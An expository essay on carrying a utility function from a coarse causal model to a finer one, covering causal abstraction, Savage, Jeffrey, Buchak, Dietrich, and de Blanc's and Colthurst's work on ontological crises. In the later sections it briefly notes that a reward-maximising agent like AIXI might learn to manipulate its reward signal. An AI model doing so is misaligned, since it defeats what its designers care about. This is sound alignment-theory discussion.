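# Carrying a utility function from a coarse causal model to a finer one

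## Causal models, coarse variables and utility functions

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome of a decision, with higher numbers for outcomes the decision-maker prefers. People usually state their preferences over coarse variables. A doctor cares about a patient's overall health and an engineer about the total heat in a boiler, although health depends on cells and heat on molecules. Suppose a decision-maker has a utility function over the coarse variables and a detailed causal model of the same system. The obvious way to combine them is to give each detailed state the utility of the coarse state it belongs to. Mathematicians call the resulting function a pullback.

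A pullback's usefulness for choosing actions depends on how well the two causal models fit together. This fit is the subject of causal abstraction, the theory of when a simple causal model correctly summarises a detailed one. Its examples include gases, voters and neural networks. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) relates neural networks to simpler, readable algorithms.

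### Models, interventions and expected utility

A structural causal model is a list of variables with an equation for each, giving its value in terms of other variables and random noise. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a room with a window and two light bulbs. B1 and B2 equal 1 when the bulbs burn, and L equals 1 when there is light in the room. The noise terms E1, E2 and E3 are fair coin flips. The equations are B1 = E1, B2 = E2 and L = OR(B1, B2, E3), so the room is light if either bulb burns or daylight comes in (E3 = 1).

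An intervention, written do(x), replaces the equations of chosen variables with constants and leaves every other equation unchanged. For example, do(B1=0) replaces B1 = E1 with B1 = 0, which someone could carry out by removing the bulb. Each intervention produces its own probability distribution over the states of the system. The chance of light is 7/8 with no intervention, 3/4 after do(B1=0), and 1/2 after both bulbs are removed.

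Intervening on a variable is different from observing it. In *Neural Causal Abstractions*, Xia and Bareinboim (2024) construct a drug study where wealthy patients are more likely to take both doses, and the two doses help only the wealthy. About 85% of patients who choose to take both doses recover, but only 50% would recover if everybody had to take both. Someone deciding whether to give the drug needs the 50% figure.

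To turn such distributions into choices, one needs a utility. Halpern and Piermont (2024), in *Subjective Causality*, define it on outcomes, where an outcome is a complete setting of the model's variables. The expected utility of an intervention is then the average utility over the distribution it produces:

EU(do(x)) = Σ P(v | do(x)) · u(v), summing over all settings v.

If light in the room adds 8 to utility and each burning bulb lowers utility by 3, leaving the room alone has an expected utility of 7 − 3 = 4. Removing one bulb gives 6 − 1.5 = 4.5 and removing both gives 4, so it is best to remove one. Halpern and Piermont's main theorem goes the other way, from preferences to a model. If someone's preferences over interventions satisfy certain axioms, there is a causal model, a probability and a utility whose expected values reproduce those preferences. A central bank's choices about interest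 rates could therefore reveal, in principle, what it believes about how those rates affect unemployment.

The mathematics of causal models does not specify which real-world actions the symbol do(x) stands for. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, illustrate the problem with a dialogue. Sofia believes that A causes B, and predicts that setting B to 5 will not change A's distribution. Omar does something that makes B equal 5, and A changes. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well. She accepts his experiment only when the data match her prediction, so no experiment could prove her wrong. A causal model makes testable predictions only relative to some rule about which actions count as which interventions. We also need such a rule when we have two models of one system.

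### From fine states to coarse ones

Call the detailed model the fine model and the simpler one the coarse model. An abstraction map, τ, sends each state of the fine model to a state of the coarse model. Xia and Bareinboim give a nutrition example in which the fine variables include grams of carbohydrate, fat and protein, and the coarse model replaces these with calories:

Z = 4C + 9F + 4P.

All the fine states that τ maps to the same coarse state form a cell. For example, a dish with 50 grams of carbohydrate and nothing else is in the same 200-calorie cell as a dish with 20 grams of fat and 5 grams of protein.

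A map from fine states to coarse states also turns any probability distribution over fine states into one over coarse states. This new distribution, called the pushforward, gives each coarse state the total probability of the fine states in its cell. If half the diners order the first dish and half the second, the pushforward puts all its probability on 200 calories.

A separate intervention map, ω, sends each allowed intervention on the fine model to an intervention on the coarse model. An example from Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, shows why only some interventions are allowed. A campaign can air either, both or neither of two advertisements to sway 99 voters, who fall into three groups of 33. The coarse model summarizes the votes as each group's total and the winner. Interventions on the advertisements carry over unchanged. But fixing the vote of voter 3 has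 no clear coarse counterpart, since the group's total still depends on the other 32 voters, so Beckers and Halpern do not allow this intervention.

Several fine interventions may map to the same coarse one, and each is an implementation of it. Rubenstein and colleagues require every coarse intervention to have at least one implementation, so that it corresponds to something a person could do. They allow more than one, because requiring exactly one would limit how much simpler the coarse model could be.

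The pullback can now be stated exactly. If u is a utility over coarse states, its pullback u∘τ is the utility over fine states given by

(u∘τ)(x) = u(τ(x)).

A fine utility is the pullback of some coarse utility exactly when it is constant on every cell. For example, a utility u over calories can represent the preferences of someone who cares only about calories, but not those of someone who also wants protein.

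The average of the pullback u∘τ over a fine distribution equals the average of u over the pushforward of that distribution, because both averages weight each coarse utility by the probability of its cell. This holds for any τ, including maps that make no causal sense.

### Why utility is a function and not a node

Many treatments of decision problems include utility as a variable in the causal model. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), which formalises what it means for an agent to intend an outcome, uses models with utility variables. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) instead leaves utility out of the graph and defines it as a function from settings of the variables to real numbers.

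Their reason for not making utilities nodes can be shown with two agents who care about the number of bicycles in the world, N. One wants as many as possible and has utility N, and the other wants as few as possible and has utility −N. If both utilities were nodes, each would fix the other by logic alone, with no causal process between them. Yet a causal model assumes that its mechanisms are independent, so that one can alter one of them and leave the rest in place. An intervention that raised the first agent's utility to 100 while holding the second's at −5 would be logically impossible, because the second's would have to be −100.

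The same difficulty arises for any quantity defined in terms of other variables. *Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023) gives the example of LDL cholesterol, HDL cholesterol and their total. A standard causal model permits simultaneous interventions on all its variables, so it would permit setting LDL to 120, HDL to 70 and the total to 180, even though 120 and 70 add up to 190. The paper fixes this by adding explicit constraints on which settings can occur. A utility node is therefore possible, but the standard model needs additions of this kind to support it. Xia and Bareinboim distinguish causing from constituting. Grams of fat partly make up the calorie count rather than cause it, and nobody can change the count without changing the grams.

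Jørgensen and colleagues make an exception in their simulation of countries voting on pollution levels. There they study interventions, such as taxation or advocacy, that change what citizens want, and they include a utility node. That seems right, since these interventions act on the preferences themselves. In the pullback question, by contrast, the preference stays fixed while the description of the world becomes more detailed, so a function is the natural object to carry across.

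### Two pumps

For example, two pumps, X1 and X2, are each off (0) or on (1). Y is 1 if their job succeeds and 0 if it fails. The fine model contains X1, X2 and Y. The coarse model replaces the two pumps with S = X1 + X2, the number running, and keeps Y. The chance of success depends only on S, with P(Y=1) equal to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 when S is 0, 1 or 2.

The abstraction map is τ(x1, x2, y) = (x1 + x2, y). It sends eight fine states to six coarse ones. The cell for "one pump running, success" contains two fine states, one for each pump that might be the one running. The coarse utility is

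u = 10Y − 2S,

so success is worth 10 and each running pump costs 2. The pullback is 10Y − 2(X1 + X2).

The allowed fine interventions set both pumps at once. Setting only the first is not allowed, because S would then depend on the state of the second pump. The expected utilities are as follows.

| Pumps set to | Coarse action | P(Y=1) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1=0, X2=0 | do(S=0) | 0.1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
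| X1=1, X2=0 | do(S=1) | 0.5 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| X1=0, X2=1 | do(S=1) | 0.5 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| X1=1, X2=1 | do(S=2) | 0.9 | 9 − 4 = 5 |

The two ways of implementing do(S=1) are both worth 3, and the coarse model alone gives the same three values, 1, 3 and 5. The coarse model is an exact abstraction, meaning that intervening on the pumps and then counting them gives the same distribution as intervening directly on the count.

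### Three meanings of "well-defined"

The claim that the pulled-back utility is "well-defined" can mean at least three things, and these are not equivalent.

Carrying a utility function to a finer model may mean only that every fine state gets one number. This holds whenever τ assigns a coarse state to every fine state, because applying u to that coarse state gives the number. The condition doesn't involve causes, so even pulling a utility function back through a map that sorts patients by surname would give every patient exactly one number.

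A decision-maker needs the stronger condition that every coarse action has one expected utility, however it is implemented. Raising total cholesterol does not meet this condition. Rubenstein and colleagues recount that researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but some diet experiments found that raising it increased heart disease and others found the reverse. LDL is now thought to be harmful and HDL protective, so two diets can raise the total equally and have opposite effects on the heart. If u penalises heart disease, every fine state has a definite utility, but "raise total cholesterol" has no single expected utility until the diet is specified. Beckers and colleagues call such an intervention ambiguous. Beckers and Halpern similarly warn modellers not to replace several variables with their sum if settings with the same sum lead to different outcomes.

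Averaging can give a merged value a single expected utility. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) considers three plans, where τ maps two to "cheap" and the third to "expensive". A new noise variable determines which cheap plan is carried out, with probabilities based on how likely each one is. The expected utility of "cheap" is then an average over the two plans, and a person who can choose between them may do better or worse than that average.

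Finally, one might want the coarse and fine models to rank actions in the same order. This also depends on the coarse model's own predictions, which can be wrong even when every coarse action has a single value in the fine model. This can happen in the drug study from Xia and Bareinboim. Let the coarse variable X be 1 if a patient takes both doses and 0 otherwise, and let u = 10Y − 5X, where Y is recovery. The fine model has three ways to implement X = 0: neither dose, the first only, or the second only. Each gives a 10% chance of recovery, so each is worth 1. Giving both doses yields a 50% chance and is worth 5 − 5 = 0. Each coarse action therefore has a single value in the fine model, and X = 0 is better.

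Xia and Bareinboim also describe a coarse model that reproduces all the observational statistics for X and Y. It takes the 85% recovery rate among people who chose both doses as the effect of giving both doses. Under that model, treatment is worth about 8.5 − 5 = 3.5 and withholding it is worth 1, so the ranking flips. The map τ and the utility u are the same in both calculations, so the error comes from the coarse model, which gets the effects of interventions wrong.

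The coarse and fine models can also rank actions the same way when a coarse action has no single expected utility. If one pump were slightly stronger than the other, the two ways of running one pump might be worth 2.8 and 3.2. The coarse action do(S=1) would then have no single expected utility, but both values would lie between 1 and 5, so a decision-maker choosing how many pumps to run would still choose correctly.

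## Utilities over coarse outcomes in decision theory since 1954

In the pump example, success was worth 10 by stipulation. A real engineer values success for its uncertain consequences, such as a dry basement or a paid invoice. Decades before anyone formalised causal abstraction, decision theorists asked where the utility of a coarse outcome comes from, and whether someone who uses that utility will choose as they would with a full description of the world.

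### Savage's small worlds

*The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first published in 1954) models a decision with states of the world, consequences and acts. An act is a function from states to consequences. If a person's preferences among acts satisfy Savage's seven postulates, the person ranks acts by expected utility, for some probability over states and some utility over consequences.

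Taken literally, this theory has a person decide once and for all how to live. Savage calls the setting of that single decision the grand world, and the simplified settings of everyday decisions small worlds. In his example, Jones can buy a sedan for a thousand dollars, buy a convertible for the same price, or keep the money. Buying the convertible is a gamble over finer outcomes, though the usual analysis treats all three options as sure enjoyments. The convertible makes up for its fragility only if Jones gets a long vacation somewhere warm, and either car is a bad purchase if someone in the family falls ill and Jones needs the cash. In Savage's terms, a small-world consequence is a grand-world act, and a small-world state is a set of grand-world states, just as a cell is a set of fine states.

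Savage calls a small world a microcosm if it satisfies the seven postulates, gives every event the same probability as the grand world does, and gives each consequence a utility equal to the expected utility of the gamble it stands for. He calls any small world that satisfies the postulates a pseudo-microcosm, whether or not it meets the other two conditions. Somewhat to his surprise, he found that every pseudo-microcosm meets the condition on utilities, though it may not meet the one on probabilities.

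Suppose the summer will be sunny or wet, with probability 1/2 each. Owning the convertible is worth 9 in a sunny summer and 3 in a wet one, and having no car is worth 0. The convertible's coarse utility is its expected utility, 6. Jones is then offered a free ticket that wins the convertible if the summer is sunny and nothing if it is wet. The ticket is worth 1/2 × 9 = 4.5, but multiplying the coarse utility by the probability of winning gives only 1/2 × 6 = 3. This is too low because the coarse utility averages in wet summers, when the ticket wins nothing.

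An observer who saw how Jones valued such tickets, and who took the convertible to be worth 6, would conclude that he thought sunshine had probability 3/4, because 3/4 × 6 = 4.5. Savage derives the general formula. If h is a better prize and g a worse one, the probability that fits the person's small-world choices is

Q(B) = P(B) · E(h − g | B) / E(h − g),

where P is the person's grand-world probability. Q exaggerates the probability of events that make the better prize more valuable. Savage's own example uses a continuum of states, so that all his postulates hold and Q still differs from P.

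The two probabilities agree if the expected difference in value between any two prizes is the same whichever small-world event occurs. This is plausible for a lottery with numbered tickets in a drum, because the number drawn does not affect how much anyone enjoys a car. But Savage could not find a general test for this condition, which he wrote "seems incapable of verification without taking the grand world much too seriously". He thought people were unlikely to be misled in practice, but he called the lack of a usable criterion "ground for caution".

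The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains that avoiding the trouble by describing outcomes in more detail creates a new difficulty for Savage. One of his postulates requires the ranking of two outcomes to be the same in every state. If a person prefers lemonade to cocoa only on hot days, the outcome must therefore be "lemonade in hot weather". But Savage also requires preferences over every act, meaning every function from states to outcomes, including one that yields "lemonade in hot weather" when the weather is cold. The more detail the outcomes contain, the more of these impossible acts a person has to rank.

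Later writers doubted that the grand world should be the standard. In *Savage Revisited*, Shafer (1986) treats small worlds as frameworks that people construct to make judgments. On this view, an expected utility calculation is an argument by analogy between a real decision and a gambler's decision in a game of pure chance, and the analogy may be poor. This fits Savage's difficulty well, since his condition is most believable for the lottery drum, which is a game of pure chance.

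Modica (1991), in *Neo-Bayesian Decision Making with Subjective Models*, drops the grand world and studies a person who suspects that their model leaves something out. They may value an act that appears to guarantee a consequence x differently from x itself, because the act's results may vary in ways they can't see. Under Modica's axioms, the value of the act lies between the value of x and that of some neutral consequence. If the neutral consequence is worth 0 and x is worth 10, the act might be worth 8, and if x is worth −10, the act might be worth −8. The more the person trusts their model, the closer the act's value is to that of x.

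### Jeffrey's rule

Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) offers a way to calculate with coarse outcomes without first finding a grand world. Jeffrey assigns desirabilities to propositions, and treats acts as propositions that a person can make true. If p can be true in several mutually exclusive ways p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, then

Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) · P(pᵢ | p).

The desirability of rain, for example, is the average desirability of a rainy day at the beach and a rainy day at home, weighted by how likely each is if it rains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that these finer cases need not be ultimate outcomes. The desirability of a rainy day at home is itself an average over still finer cases.

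An average lies between the values that go into it. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* illustrates this with someone who prefers the Museum of Jurassic Technology to the Getty Museum. That person ranks the prospect of visiting one or the other below a certain visit to the Museum of Jurassic Technology and above a certain visit to the Getty.

Jeffrey's rule gives the right value for Jones's ticket. The proposition that he takes it divides into a sunny summer with a convertible, worth 9, and a wet summer without one, worth 0, so its desirability is 4.5. The rule gives the same answer however one divides up the possibilities, a property that Joyce (2000) calls partition invariance in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*. Savage's formula is sure to be correct only when outcomes settle everything the person cares about. Joyce argues that any reasonable theory needs partition invariance,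 because people never face decisions described in that much detail.

In Jeffrey's theory, the value of a coarse outcome changes with what else one knows. "Jones has the convertible" is worth 6, but "Jones has the convertible and the summer is sunny" is worth 9. A pullback, however, requires one fixed number for each coarse state.

The weights in Jeffrey's rule are also ordinary conditional probabilities, which measure what an act is evidence for rather than what it causes. These weights would overstate the benefit of treatment in Xia and Bareinboim's drug study. Joyce therefore rejects Jeffrey's theory as a rule for choosing acts but keeps it as an account of rational desire that causal decision theory can build on. The averaging works equally well with the probabilities P(pᵢ | do(x)) that an intervention produces.

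### Averaging up and pulling back

Jeffrey's rule computes the utility of a coarse outcome as the probability-weighted average of the utilities of the finer cases it contains. The pullback instead starts with the coarse outcome's utility and assigns it to each of those cases. Averaging the pulled-back utilities returns the original coarse utility. However, if fine utilities are averaged first, the pullback generally can't recover them, because averaging discards the differences between cases.

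Suppose a diner's coarse utility is 4 for a 200-calorie meal and 8 for a 400-calorie meal. Pulling it back assigns 4 to every 200-calorie dish, so averaging over those dishes returns 4 whatever their probabilities. In general, pulling back and then averaging returns the original utility of every coarse outcome with positive probability.

Now suppose the diner also cares about protein and has a fine utility v over dishes. The two dishes within each cell are equally likely.

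| Dish | Calories | v | v averaged, then pulled back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 g carbohydrate | 200 | 2 | 4 |
| 20 g fat, 5 g protein | 200 | 6 | 4 |
| 100 g carbohydrate | 400 | 5 | 8 |
| 40 g fat, 10 g protein | 400 | 11 | 8 |

The averages are 4 and 8, the same coarse utility as before, but pulling them back doesn't recover v. Averaging removes all the variation inside each cell, which can reverse a choice. The diner prefers the small dish with protein to the large plate of carbohydrate, by 6 to 5. After averaging and pulling back, the large plate has the higher utility, by 8 to 4.

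Averaging also depends on probabilities in a way that pulling back does not. If three quarters of 200-calorie meals were plain carbohydrate, the average for that cell would be 3 instead of 4. A coarse utility obtained by averaging thus has one particular mixture of fine states built into it. To see when this matters, write the expected utility of an action a as

EU(a) = Σ P(z | do(a)) · [Σ P(x | z, do(a)) · v(x)],

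where the outer sum runs over coarse states z and the inner one over the fine states x in each cell. The bracket is an average of v within a cell. If the mixture inside each cell is the same under every action, so is the bracket, and one coarse utility gives the correct value for all of them. If v is constant on each cell, the mixture makes no difference. Otherwise an action can change the mixture and make the average wrong, as Jones's ticket did by delivering the convertible only in sunny summers.

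### Decision rules that are sensitive to grouping

All of this assumes that the decision-maker maximises expected utility. Expected utility is an average, and averaging the group averages with the right weights gives the overall average. Some other decision rules also work when outcomes are grouped. Someone who judges each option by its worst possible outcome can give each group the value of its worst member, and the lowest of these values is still the worst overall.

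Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory does not have this property. Buchak designed it to permit more caution than expected utility theory allows. It starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. With utilities u₁ to uₙ in order from worst to best,

REU = u₁ + Σ r(P(u ≥ uᵢ)) · (uᵢ − uᵢ₋₁), summing from i = 2 to n.

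If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person has r(p) < p, for example r(p) = p².

Suppose a gamble yields 0, 1 or 2 with probability 1/3 each. With r(p) = p², its risk-weighted value is (2/3)² × 1 + (1/3)² × 1 = 5/9. We can group 0 and 1 into a coarse outcome. Given that one of them occurs, each has probability 1/2, so the group's risk-weighted value is (1/2)² × 1 = 1/4. The coarse gamble then yields 1/4 with probability 2/3 and 2 with probability 1/3, and its risk-weighted value is 1/4 + (1/3)² × 7/4 = 4/9. The expected utility is 1 before and after grouping.

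Pulling utilities back from the coarse model to the fine one leaves the probability of each utility value unchanged, so a gamble keeps its value under any rule that depends only on those probabilities. Averaging fine utilities to get coarse ones, however, relies on expected utility. For example, if the coarse utilities are 1/4 and 2, a pullback assigns 1/4 to both fine outcomes in the group, and the gamble is worth 4/9 at either level.

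Buchak replies that the theory applies only to final outcomes, whose value does not depend on any further facts. This is consistent, but it makes the theory's best-known application harder to defend. In the Allais paradox, most people prefer a sure $1 million (A) to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing (B). Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million (C) to an 11% chance of $1 million (D). No expected utility maximiser can have both preferences, but Buchak's theory allows them. For example, if $0, $1 million and $5 million have utilities 0, 1 and 2, and r(p) = p², then A scores 1 against 0.9901 for B, and C scores 0.02 against 0.0121 for D.

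But "$1 million" isn't a final outcome, since a millionaire can still fall ill or lose the money in a lawsuit. Suppose each prize instead leads to a normal distribution of final utilities, centred on 0, 1 or 2 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Now B ranks above A, by about 0.900 to 0.887, while C still ranks above D. With r(p) = p², a gamble's value is the average of the worse of two independent draws from it. When both draws come from the same normal distribution, the worse one is on average 0.113 below the centre. This always happens under A but only about 80% of the time under B, so the background risk lowers B's value less.

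A wins with this r only if the standard deviation is below about 0.09. Bad luck equivalent to losing $1 million would then be eleven standard deviations from the mean, which is hard to believe of anyone's life. Money does seem to buy security and so narrow the distribution, as a defender of the theory could point out, but B still wins if the standard deviations are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 for the three prizes. If the defender instead let people decide for themselves where to stop describing outcomes, the recommendation would depend on how they happened to frame the choice.

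### When a person's outcomes become finer

Savage, Jeffrey and Buchak each assume that the fine outcomes already have values, but a person who has only thought in coarse terms may have no such values to average. *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness* (Dietrich, 2018) extends Savage's theory to people whose concepts change. In each context, a person's outcomes and states are cells in partitions of finer, objective possibilities. Someone might at first distinguish only between being rich and being poor, and later separate being rich and healthy from being rich and sick. New experience or the way somebody presents a choice can cause such a change.

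Dietrich proves that six axioms hold exactly when the person maximises expected utility in every context and revises utilities and probabilities by three rules. Under the first two, the probabilities of events that survive a change of context keep their proportions, and enough probabilities stay fixed to represent objective risks. Under the third, the utilities of surviving outcomes can change only by multiplying them all by the same positive number and adding the same constant. Suppose being poor, getting by and being comfortable had utilities 0, 4 and 10, and all three outcomes survive while "rich" splits in two. Their new utilities could be 1, 3 and 6, which are the old numbers halved plus 1. They could not be 1, 3 and 4, because the step from getting by to being comfortable must remain one and a half times the step from being poor to getting by.

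Dietrich shows that utilities from different contexts cannot always be put on a common scale, even though rescaling or shifting them makes no difference to choices within a single context. For example, suppose a shop describes its prizes in three ways. When it mentions wine and cheese, a second bottle adds as much utility as a second cheese. When it mentions cheese and books, a second cheese adds as much as a second book. When it mentions books and wine, a second book adds twice as much as a second bottle. Each pair of descriptions obeys Dietrich's rule for the prizes they share, but no choice of scales makes all three agree. Dietrich notes that earlier theories by Ahn and Ergin and by Karni and Vierø, by contrast, revise only probabilities.

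The rules do not determine the utilities of newly separated outcomes. A pullback would give "rich and healthy" and "rich and sick" the old utility of "rich", and Jeffrey's rule would make the old utility an average of the two new ones. Dietrich's theory permits either but requires neither. That is reasonable for someone who had never considered illness, because the old utility could not have reflected a view about it. But the theory therefore provides no method for calculating the new utilities from the old. Researchers on artificial agents began to look for such a method in 2011.

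## Translating a utility function into a new world model, 2011 to 2013

The designers of an artificial agent may write its utility function in terms of one model of the world, and the agent may later adopt a better model. De Blanc (2011) calls this problem an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An ontology here is an agent's model of its environment. His example is an agent that knows classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Its utility depends on temperature, which depends on the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms, leaving the agent unable to work out how desirable a state is.

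Defining utility over the agent's sensory inputs avoids the problem, because the possible inputs stay the same when the model changes. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, does this by maximising a reward signal. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about what happens in the environment, and a reward signal is only a proxy for that, which the agent might learn to manipulate.

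Another way is never to let the agent abandon its old model. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, describes a possible result. Its example is an agent that wants as much diamond as possible and can only consider worlds made of classical atoms. When the agent sees the results of quantum experiments, its simplest explanation is that an enormous computer, also made of classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and controlling what the agent sees. The agent then tries to make diamonds in the imaginary world outside the simulation.

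De Blanc instead wants programmers to write a utility function for a model they understand, and a systematic procedure to translate it into other models. For simplicity, he considers only an old model and a new one. In his worked example, the old model is coarser.

### De Blanc's method

De Blanc works with finite-state models. At each time step the agent sends a motor symbol, such as "left". The model moves to a new hidden state, with probabilities that depend on the motor symbol and the previous state, and then emits a sensor symbol, with probabilities that depend on the new state. A model with n states consists of one n × n transition matrix Tˣ for each motor symbol x, and one output matrix A with a row for each sensor symbol and a column for each state. Each column of these matrices is a probability distribution. The old and new models have the same motor and sensor symbols.

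The translation uses a map φ from new states to old ones. The map is stochastic, so it sends a new state s to a probability distribution over old states o. Composing it with the old utility U gives

(U∘φ)(s) = Σ φ(o | s) · U(o), summing over old states o.

If φ maps each fine state to a single coarse state with certainty, the translated utility function is the ordinary pullback. Otherwise, the utility of a fine state is an average over the coarse states it might correspond to, whereas Jeffrey's rule averages over the fine states inside one coarse outcome.

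De Blanc sets three requirements for φ:

1. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, and not on how anyone labels their states.
2. If the models are isomorphic, meaning identical except for the names of their states, φ should be an isomorphism.
3. If the models are nearly isomorphic, φ should nearly be an isomorphism.

He concedes that the second requirement may seem irrelevant, since an agent has no need to switch between identical models, but it is a special case of the third. He argues for the third on the grounds that both models describe the same reality, so both should resemble it and therefore each other. This is plausible when an agent has miscounted the rooms in a building, but less so when it moves from classical to quantum physics, because the two models may predict similar temperatures with very different structures.

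De Blanc wants the map to be as close to an isomorphism as possible, so he adds a second stochastic map, ψ, from old states to new ones. He writes it φ⁻¹, although it may not be a true inverse. He borrows from computer science the idea of bisimulation, in which each of two systems can simulate the other. An action's result in the new model can be predicted by translating the current state into the old model with φ, applying the action there, and translating the result back with ψ. This prediction should be close to the new model's own, and the same should hold in the other direction. The two models' predictions of what the agent will see should also match.

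De Blanc measures closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a true distribution P and an approximation Q, it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) · ln(P(i)/Q(i)).

If P is certain of one outcome, this equals −ln of the probability that Q gives to that outcome. A Q that gives it probability 1 costs nothing, one that gives it 0.5 costs 0.69, and one that rules it out has an infinite cost. For two matrices, D is the sum over their columns. With subscript 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one, de Blanc chooses φ and ψ to minimise

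Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ).

These sensor terms follow de Blanc's description in words. The paper's printed equation has an extra map in each sensor term, which makes the matrix sizes incompatible.

In the forum thread *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one commenter asked why de Blanc had chosen this divergence, which is not symmetric. The total is symmetric, since swapping the two models and the two maps leaves it unchanged. But the asymmetry within each term has an effect that de Blanc does not discuss. The penalty is infinite when an approximation gives zero probability to something that has positive probability in the model being approximated, so the method favours maps that spread their probability.

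### From four locations to five

De Blanc tests the method on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes there are four locations in a row. It can move left or right, stays put if it tries to move past an end, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its utility is 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere. It then discovers there are five locations. De Blanc thinks it should still go to the right end, or perhaps, "stretching plausibility a bit", stop one step short, since the corridor is longer than expected.

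He searched for φ and ψ by hill-climbing, which starts from random maps and repeatedly makes small changes that improve the score. The search found several local optima, maps that no small change improves, though better maps may exist. The best result of ten runs sends the middle location to its two neighbours in the old model with probabilities of about 0.503 and 0.496, and every other location almost entirely to one old location. The last column of the table shows the same map applied to a different goal, where the old locations have utilities 0, 1, 2 and 3.

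| New location | Old location under φ | Utility if the goal is the right end | Utility if further right is always better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | about 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The translated utility for de Blanc's goal is 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere, as he hoped. The agent still has to plan with the new model, because its old plan of moving three times from the left end would now leave it one location short of the right end.

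Even with the best map found, the old model predicts movement poorly. An agent that moves right from the middle is certain to arrive at location 4. The map translates the middle into an almost even mixture of old locations 2 and 3. Moving each of these one step right in the old model and translating back gives location 4 a probability of only about 0.36, and location 5 almost 0.5.

This goal is an easy test because the agent can sense when it is at the right end. Any map that matches the two models' sensor readings must send the new right end, and no other new location, to the old right end, so the sensor readings alone determine the translated utility. The transition matrices matter for goals that distinguish between interior locations, such as the one in the last column.

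De Blanc called the method ad hoc and said that he meant it as a first step. It covers only finite-state models and is too slow for large ones. He left open what to do when an agent's sensors or motors change, when the two models use time steps of different lengths, or when states are continuous. He also wondered whether to drop the distinction between being unsure which model is correct and being unsure which state the world is in. One could then use a single large model, give utilities to only some of its states, and have the agent generalise to the rest. A commenter in the forum thread thought it was premature to look for specific algorithms because choosing a new ontology raised so many hard philosophical problems.

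### Colthurst's staircase

Colthurst (2013) raised two objections, in a post originally on Google+. The smaller one is that an agent should rarely need to construct φ, because the evidence for a new model usually suggests how it relates to the old one. Special relativity, for instance, limited relative velocities to the speed of light and explained how to combine velocities within that limit. This seems right for mature scientific theories. In the corridor, however, the agent can learn that there are five locations without learning how the three interior ones correspond to the old two.

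His larger objection is that U∘φ may be the wrong utility even when φ is right. Suppose an agent thinks the world is a line of ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, and wants to get as far along it as possible, so U(x) = x. It then discovers that there are 100 positions, numbered 0 to 99, and that each old position was a block of ten. The map is φ(x) = floor(x/10), so positions 10 to 19 all map to old position 1.

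The composed utility is a step function, equal to 1 at every position from 10 to 19 and rising to 2 at position 20. The agent would prefer 20 to 19 but be indifferent between 10 and 19, and once it reached 90 it would have no reason to go on to 99. Colthurst compares this to aliasing in signal processing, where coarse sampling produces jagged edges. He thinks the agent would really want something smooth, such as U′(x) = x/10.

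Engineers can remove jagged edges by filtering out high frequencies, but this requires states that fit naturally into ordinary space, and the states of a world model may not. Colthurst therefore proposes a prior, or probability distribution, over utility functions. The agent chooses the most probable function whose average over each block equals that block's old utility. His own candidate, x/10, does not quite meet this condition. It averages 1.45 instead of 1 over the block from 10 to 19, and its average over every other block is also 0.45 too high. Subtracting 0.45 everywhere fixes this without changing any preference.

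The prior has to come from what Colthurst calls meta-preferences. He suggests favouring utility functions that are smooth (states that an action can easily connect have similar utilities), that respect the symmetries of the world, and that short, fast programs can compute. He stresses that mathematics won't settle the choice of prior. If programmers make a robot risk-averse about one resource and it later discovers another, only its meta-preferences, or knowledge of how the two resources substitute for each other, could make it risk-averse about the second. Designers would therefore have to supply good meta-preferences as well as a good utility function.

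Requiring smoothness still leaves many possible utility functions. If two old positions with utilities 0 and 1 are each split into two, a prior that favours straight lines gives the four new positions utilities of −0.25, 0.25, 0.75 and 1.25. A prior that favours small steps between neighbours, measured by the sum of their squares, gives −1/6, 1/6, 5/6 and 7/6. Both sets of utilities satisfy Colthurst's constraint and rank the positions in the same order. But they lead to different choices between the second position for certain and a gamble with a 40% chance of the third and a 60% chance of the first. Under the straight-line prior, the certain option has the higher expected utility (0.25 against 0.15), while under the other prior the gamble does (about 0.23 against 0.17).

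### When a stochastic map removes the steps

A reader replied to Colthurst that de Blanc's φ is stochastic. The composed utility is therefore an average over old states, and if the probabilities change gradually from one position to the next, so does the utility.

This can work perfectly in Colthurst's example. Suppose φ sends position 33 to old position 3, position 44 to old position 4, and the ten positions between them to mixtures that shift steadily from 3 to 4. If the rest of the line follows the same pattern, the composed utility is x/11. This is a rescaled version of x/10, so it gives the same preferences, and the agent now has a reason to go to 99.

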